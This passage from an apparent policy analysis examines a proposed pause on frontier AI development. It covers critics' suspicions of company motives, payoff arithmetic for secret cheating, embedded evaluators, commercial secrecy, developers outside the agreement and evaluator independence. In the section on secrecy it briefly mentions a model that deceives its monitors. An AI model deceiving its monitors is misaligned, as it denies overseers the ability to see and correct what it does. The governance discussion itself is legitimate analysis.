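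Critics also doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would protect Anthropic from newer companies that could not afford to comply, and might also hurt open models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race when its head proposed slowing it.

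A pause that protects the public can look like one that protects profits, since both restrict what companies sell. The charge that a pause protects profits is strongest where the leading companies set the terms and decide when to end it, and weaker where a public authority does so and limits only the most powerful models. Amodei's essay says that regulation covering all American frontier companies would be the most effective method, because it reaches those unwilling to cooperate. Such a law would also remove the need for a waiver, though the suspicion that large companies had shaped it would remain.

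### Checking that everyone has stopped

A company could promise to pause but continue in secret. In the earlier example of racing, two companies get 3 each per round while both hold back, and 1 each while both go ahead. A company that cheats gets 4 per round until its rival notices, and 1 after that. With six rounds left, a company gains from cheating only if it stays hidden for more than four of them. Verification can therefore be imperfect as long as it is fairly quick. A company that cheats in the final round faces no later penalty, so a pause with a fixed end date is harder to enforce than one that ends when the companies have met agreed conditions.

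Embedded evaluators could do much of the checking, since they would see training runs that outsiders cannot. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but prevent anyone from comparing the companies directly. A single evaluator for all the companies could compare them, but its mistakes would affect every company at once, as Irregular's did. Separate evaluators reporting to a common body would avoid both problems.

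### Secrecy

Information that reveals a danger is often commercially valuable. Details of a model's training, for example, may explain why it deceives its monitors and also help a rival build a better model. Companies therefore want to remove such details from reports, but outsiders then have to trust conclusions they cannot check.

Apollo's terms offer a partial answer, because an evaluator that can say what it had to leave out at least shows readers where evidence is missing. The terms are weaker on what employees tell evaluators, which Apollo may publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

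### Developers outside the agreement

A joint decision binds only those who join it. Suppose five developers decide by majority vote and one outsider acts on its own estimate. With V* = −1, the chance that the step goes ahead is 18%, compared with 65% if all six acted alone. With two outsiders, the chance is 31%, compared with 70% if all seven acted alone. An incomplete agreement is therefore still worth having if its members keep to it even when outsiders go ahead.

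A company that loses customers to a competitor outside an agreement has a reason to leave it, and a country that suspects the agreement is aimed at it has a reason to stay out. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto. If agreements among American and allied companies are meant to lead to a wider one, they would have to avoid confirming that suspicion.

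### Who would hold the power

A group that can stop a release can also misuse that power, and its mistakes affect every developer. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all. The American Conservative adds that some evaluators have ties to the companies. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the article notes that part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties do not show that METR's findings are biased, but critics have less reason to trust an evaluator when the company it assesses helped to choose it.

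Including outsiders in the vote would reduce both the effect of bias and the concentration of power. Suppose five developers each overrate a step with V* = −1 by half a typical error. A majority of them would approve it 17% of the time. If four outsiders without this bias joined the vote, and approval required five of the nine votes, the group would approve the step 4% of the time. This assumes that, apart from the bias, the outsiders judge the step as accurately as the developers do, which would require access to the developers' test results.
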